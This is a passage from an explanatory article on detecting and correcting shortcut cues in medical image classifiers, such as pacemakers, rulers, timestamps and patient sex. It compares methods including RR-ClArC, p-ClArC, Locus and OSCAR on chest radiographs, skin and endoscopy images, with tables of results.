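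In CheXpert, pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart. The direction ranked radiographs with pacemakers above those without, reaching an AUC of up to 0.98 in VGG-16 and 0.97 in ResNet-50, but only 0.86 in a vision transformer. The result depended heavily on the choice of layer, and an early layer of VGG-16 gave an AUC of only 0.70. Some top-scoring images without a pacemaker tag did show a pacemaker, so the ranking can also reveal missing tags.

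These scores don't show how well the loop works without existing labels. The team fit the direction using pacemaker labels that other researchers had already made, whereas a developer facing an unknown artifact would start with a handful of images from one unusual group. The study covers only finding and outlining pacemakers, and does not report whether correcting for them improved the diagnosis of an enlarged heart.

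It does report corrections for brightness, a diffuse cue. The team brightened 10% of the training radiographs that showed an enlarged heart, then tested the networks on ordinary images and brightened copies. The variant RR-ClArC applies the idea of RRR inside the network by penalizing how strongly the output changes along the artifact's direction. Reactive p-ClArC changes the activations only when an image meets a condition, such as appearing to contain the artifact. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary images, then on brightened ones.

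| Correction | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 / 53 | 81 / 44 | 80 / 25 |
| RR-ClArC | 83 / 82 | 82 / 79 | 80 / 31 |
| p-ClArC | 77 / 78 | 72 / 76 | 80 / 32 |
| Reactive p-ClArC | 83 / 78 | 81 / 76 | 80 / 32 |

RR-ClArC almost removed the effect of brightness in both CNNs without lowering accuracy on ordinary images, but the corrections barely helped the transformer. The CNN results are encouraging for scanner traces, although real scanners differ by more than a uniform change in brightness, and the team knew exactly which images it had altered.

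### How accurate are the automatic masks?

The team measured mask accuracy on two inserted artifacts whose exact locations it knew. The artifacts were a black surround like the view through a microscope, added to 20% of the melanoma training images, and a timestamp, added to 10% of the endoscopy images that showed disease. The score is the overlap between the automatic and exact masks, where 1 is a perfect match.

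For timestamps, the best layer scored 0.60 in VGG-16 and 0.68 in ResNet-50. For the microscope artifact, the best scores were only 0.14 and 0.16, because the networks responded to the edge of the circle and the masks left out the rest.

Poor masks turned out to be surprisingly useful. The table gives accuracy in percent when every test image contains the artifact.

| Correction | Microscope, VGG-16 | Timestamp, VGG-16 | Microscope, ResNet-50 | Timestamp, ResNet-50 |
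|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 67 | 28 | 62 |
| RRR, automatic masks | 73 | 95 | 43 | 76 |
| RRR, exact masks | 73 | 96 | 51 | 82 |
| RR-ClArC, no masks | 64 | 95 | 76 | 96 |

In VGG-16, automatic masks that missed most of the microscope artifact worked as well as exact ones, likely because they covered the part the network was using. Ghitu and colleagues similarly found that shrinking exact masks did little harm. In ResNet-50, exact masks were better by 6 to 8 points, but neither kind came close to restoring the network's accuracy of 87% and 97% on clean images.

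RR-ClArC did much better there without any masks. If that result holds for natural artifacts, a developer with reliable tags may not need outlines. The result did not hold for the transformer, where RRR with exact masks raised accuracy on the microscope images from 27% to 59% and RR-ClArC reached only 31%.

Inserted artifacts make the test easier, because they vary less than real rulers or ink and the researchers have perfect tags for them. The researchers show example masks for real rulers, patches and pacemakers but do not score them against outlines drawn by people.

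### Damage to valid features

A correction can also remove information the network needs. When the team applied p-ClArC to VGG-16 for the microscope artifact, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85% to 42%. In the endoscopy task, removing the timestamp direction lowered accuracy on clean images from 97% to 78%. The radiograph results above show smaller losses of the same kind.

Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage and attribute it to overlapping directions. For example, a network may represent skin tone and the colors of a suspicious lesion in partly the same way, so suppressing one also weakens the other. Reactive p-ClArC avoids most of the harm because it leaves most clean images uncorrected. Its clean accuracy is 84% on the skin images and 97% on the endoscopy images. It can still remove valid information from images that contain the artifact.

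Part of the problem is how the software finds the direction. Suppose one internal feature rises with both the patch and the lighting, and a second rises only with the lighting. The classifier that best detects patches subtracts the second feature from the first, which cancels the lighting. But the patch changes only the first feature, so a correction along the classifier's direction also changes a feature unrelated to patches.

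Pahde and colleagues recommend a different calculation for corrections, based on how each activation varies with the tag. For yes-or-no tags, this simplifies to the average activations of images with the artifact minus the average for those without it. In the example, the resulting direction involves only the first feature if average lighting is the same in both groups. If patched images are also brighter, the direction will include brightness again.

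### Masks from anatomy models

Software can also outline the anatomy and treat everything else as background. Locus, the method Hossain and colleagues introduced in *Learning To Focus*, gets its masks from Medical SAM3, a large pretrained segmentation model that accepts text prompts such as "lungs". The model often outlined only one lung when given the whole radiograph, so Locus divides the image into parts, prompts the model on each one and combines the results.

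Most explanation penalties punish any attribution outside the relevant region. Locus has a penalty that is often zero:

Locus penalty = max(0, average attribution outside − average attribution inside)

If the average is 0.4 inside the mask and 0.3 outside, there is no penalty. If the outside average rises to 0.5, the penalty is 0.1. The method therefore tolerates rough masks and lets the network use some of the surroundings.

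The penalty can also miss small shortcut cues because it averages attribution over the whole background. Suppose a ruler fills 5% of the background and has an attribution of 1, while the rest of the background has none. The background average is only 0.05, so a lesion with an average attribution of 0.1 would avoid any penalty, even if the network relied heavily on the ruler. A hospital token usually fills an even smaller share of the image.

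On HAM10000, the public collection of skin images, Locus raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.0 percentage points across three CNNs. Training on images with the background blacked out lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 7.1 points, which suggests that the background contained useful information, whether legitimate evidence or shortcut cues. On NIH chest radiographs, the gain with Locus was 2.1 to 8.4 points.

Locus usually beat a method that relies on expert marks, but the two also have different penalties and training procedures, so the comparison doesn't show that software's masks are better than experts'. Hossain and colleagues also varied the penalty's strength on 98 breast ultrasound images. Accuracy was 86.73% (85 correct) without Locus and between 85.71% (84 correct) and 87.76% (86 correct) with it, a difference of at most one image.

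None of these tests removed or added a ruler, patch or token. The closest one altered the brightness, contrast, blur and noise of chest radiographs, and Locus kept its accuracy better than ordinary training did. The segmentation model also failed on some skin images with hair or ruler marks, which are among those where a correction might matter most.

Someone must still choose the prompt. "Lungs" is a sensible choice for pneumonia, but if the network also has to recognize an enlarged heart, that prompt would mark the heart as background. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that too narrow a prompt can direct the penalty at the wrong region.

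### Locating a cue by comparing networks

OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares three networks to try to locate cues that people cannot see. The first is the network under test. The second is trained for the same diagnostic task, but on data in which the suspected attribute, such as sex, does not predict the diagnosis. The third is trained to predict the attribute.

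The software divides each attribution map into regions, ranks them by importance and takes each region's median rank over all test images. It then uses the balanced network's ranking to predict the rankings of the tested network and the attribute network, and correlates the two sets of prediction errors. A high partial correlation means the tested network resembles the attribute network in ways the balanced network does not explain. The regions that contribute most to the correlation form a map of the suspected shortcut.

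In a test on CheXpert, almost all the training images with a pleural effusion came from women and almost all those without one came from men. The partial correlation was at least 0.90 for ResNet-50 and fell toward zero as the researchers balanced the data. The contributing regions were spread over the chest, possibly because breast tissue casts a broad shadow on a radiograph.

Such a map is hard to use to correct a model. When the researchers reduced the weight of the suspect regions, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for ResNet-50 and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another CNN. The same technique raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% on photographs of faces, where the cues for sex have a more definite location.

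OSCAR doesn't require outlines, but it needs a tag for the attribute on every training image and enough balanced data to train the reference network. A developer with that much balanced data might do better to use the reference network itself. The images must also line up with one another, as chest radiographs roughly do, but in skin images a ruler can lie on any side of a mole.

### A network can detect a cue without using it

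Most of these methods look for a cue in the network's internal features, but finding it there does not prove that the diagnosis depends on it. In the CheXpert experiment, a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the biased ResNet-50's internal features with an AUC of 0.92. The AUC was almost as high, at 0.91, for the balanced network, which relied on sex much less.

The same caution applies to concept directions, because a developer could find a clear direction for an artifact that needs no correction. *ICON decomposition* (2026) checks an auditing method for false positives by using a skin classifier trained on images without the microscope artifact, a black circle. That classifier cannot have learned to use the artifact for diagnosis, but its early layers should still respond to it.

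*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer component that focused on printed text in 62% of clinical chest radiographs. Removing it and two similar components did not detectably change the measured output. The paper concludes that the text signal is spread too widely for standard evaluation to detect. The output may instead have barely depended on the text. Swapping or erasing the text in the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers in COVID-19 radiographs, would help distinguish between these explanations.

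### Artifact or sign of disease?

A cue that clearly changes a model's diagnosis may still be legitimate. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) has experts guide changes to named concepts in a network, and uses the predictions that flip to separate causal concepts from spurious ones. A flipped prediction shows that the network uses a concept, but judging whether that use is medically valid requires medical knowledge.

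Anders and colleagues say that deciding whether a feature is an artifact often requires expert knowledge of the field. Pahde and colleagues add that an unusual group of images may reflect valid reasoning that the network rarely needs, and they recommend that developers and medical experts examine the groups together. Rare diseases would produce such groups.

In melanoma images, the software found one group of internal features that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint, which the study lists as an artifact. The tint could come from ink or the camera, but a blue-white veil over part of a lesion is also one of the standard signs of melanoma. A dermatologist would therefore need to look at the images before anyone trained the network to ignore blue.

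Experts can't check only the odd groups either, because a very common shortcut may not look odd. In the electrocardiogram data, the researchers added noise to half of the recordings from patients with one heart condition. The affected recordings formed a coherent group but did not look unusual, because relying on the noise had become one of the network's normal ways of recognizing the condition. Another tool, which sorts the ways the network typically reaches its predictions into a few patterns, revealed the shortcut.

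Software reduces the work from outlining thousands of images to judging a few groups and checking the images it ranks highest. It also makes a wrong judgment more harmful. A dermatologist who mistakenly outlines a blue-white veil as ink spoils one training image, but if a team labels a group of these veils as an artifact, the software will mask the veil wherever it finds it.
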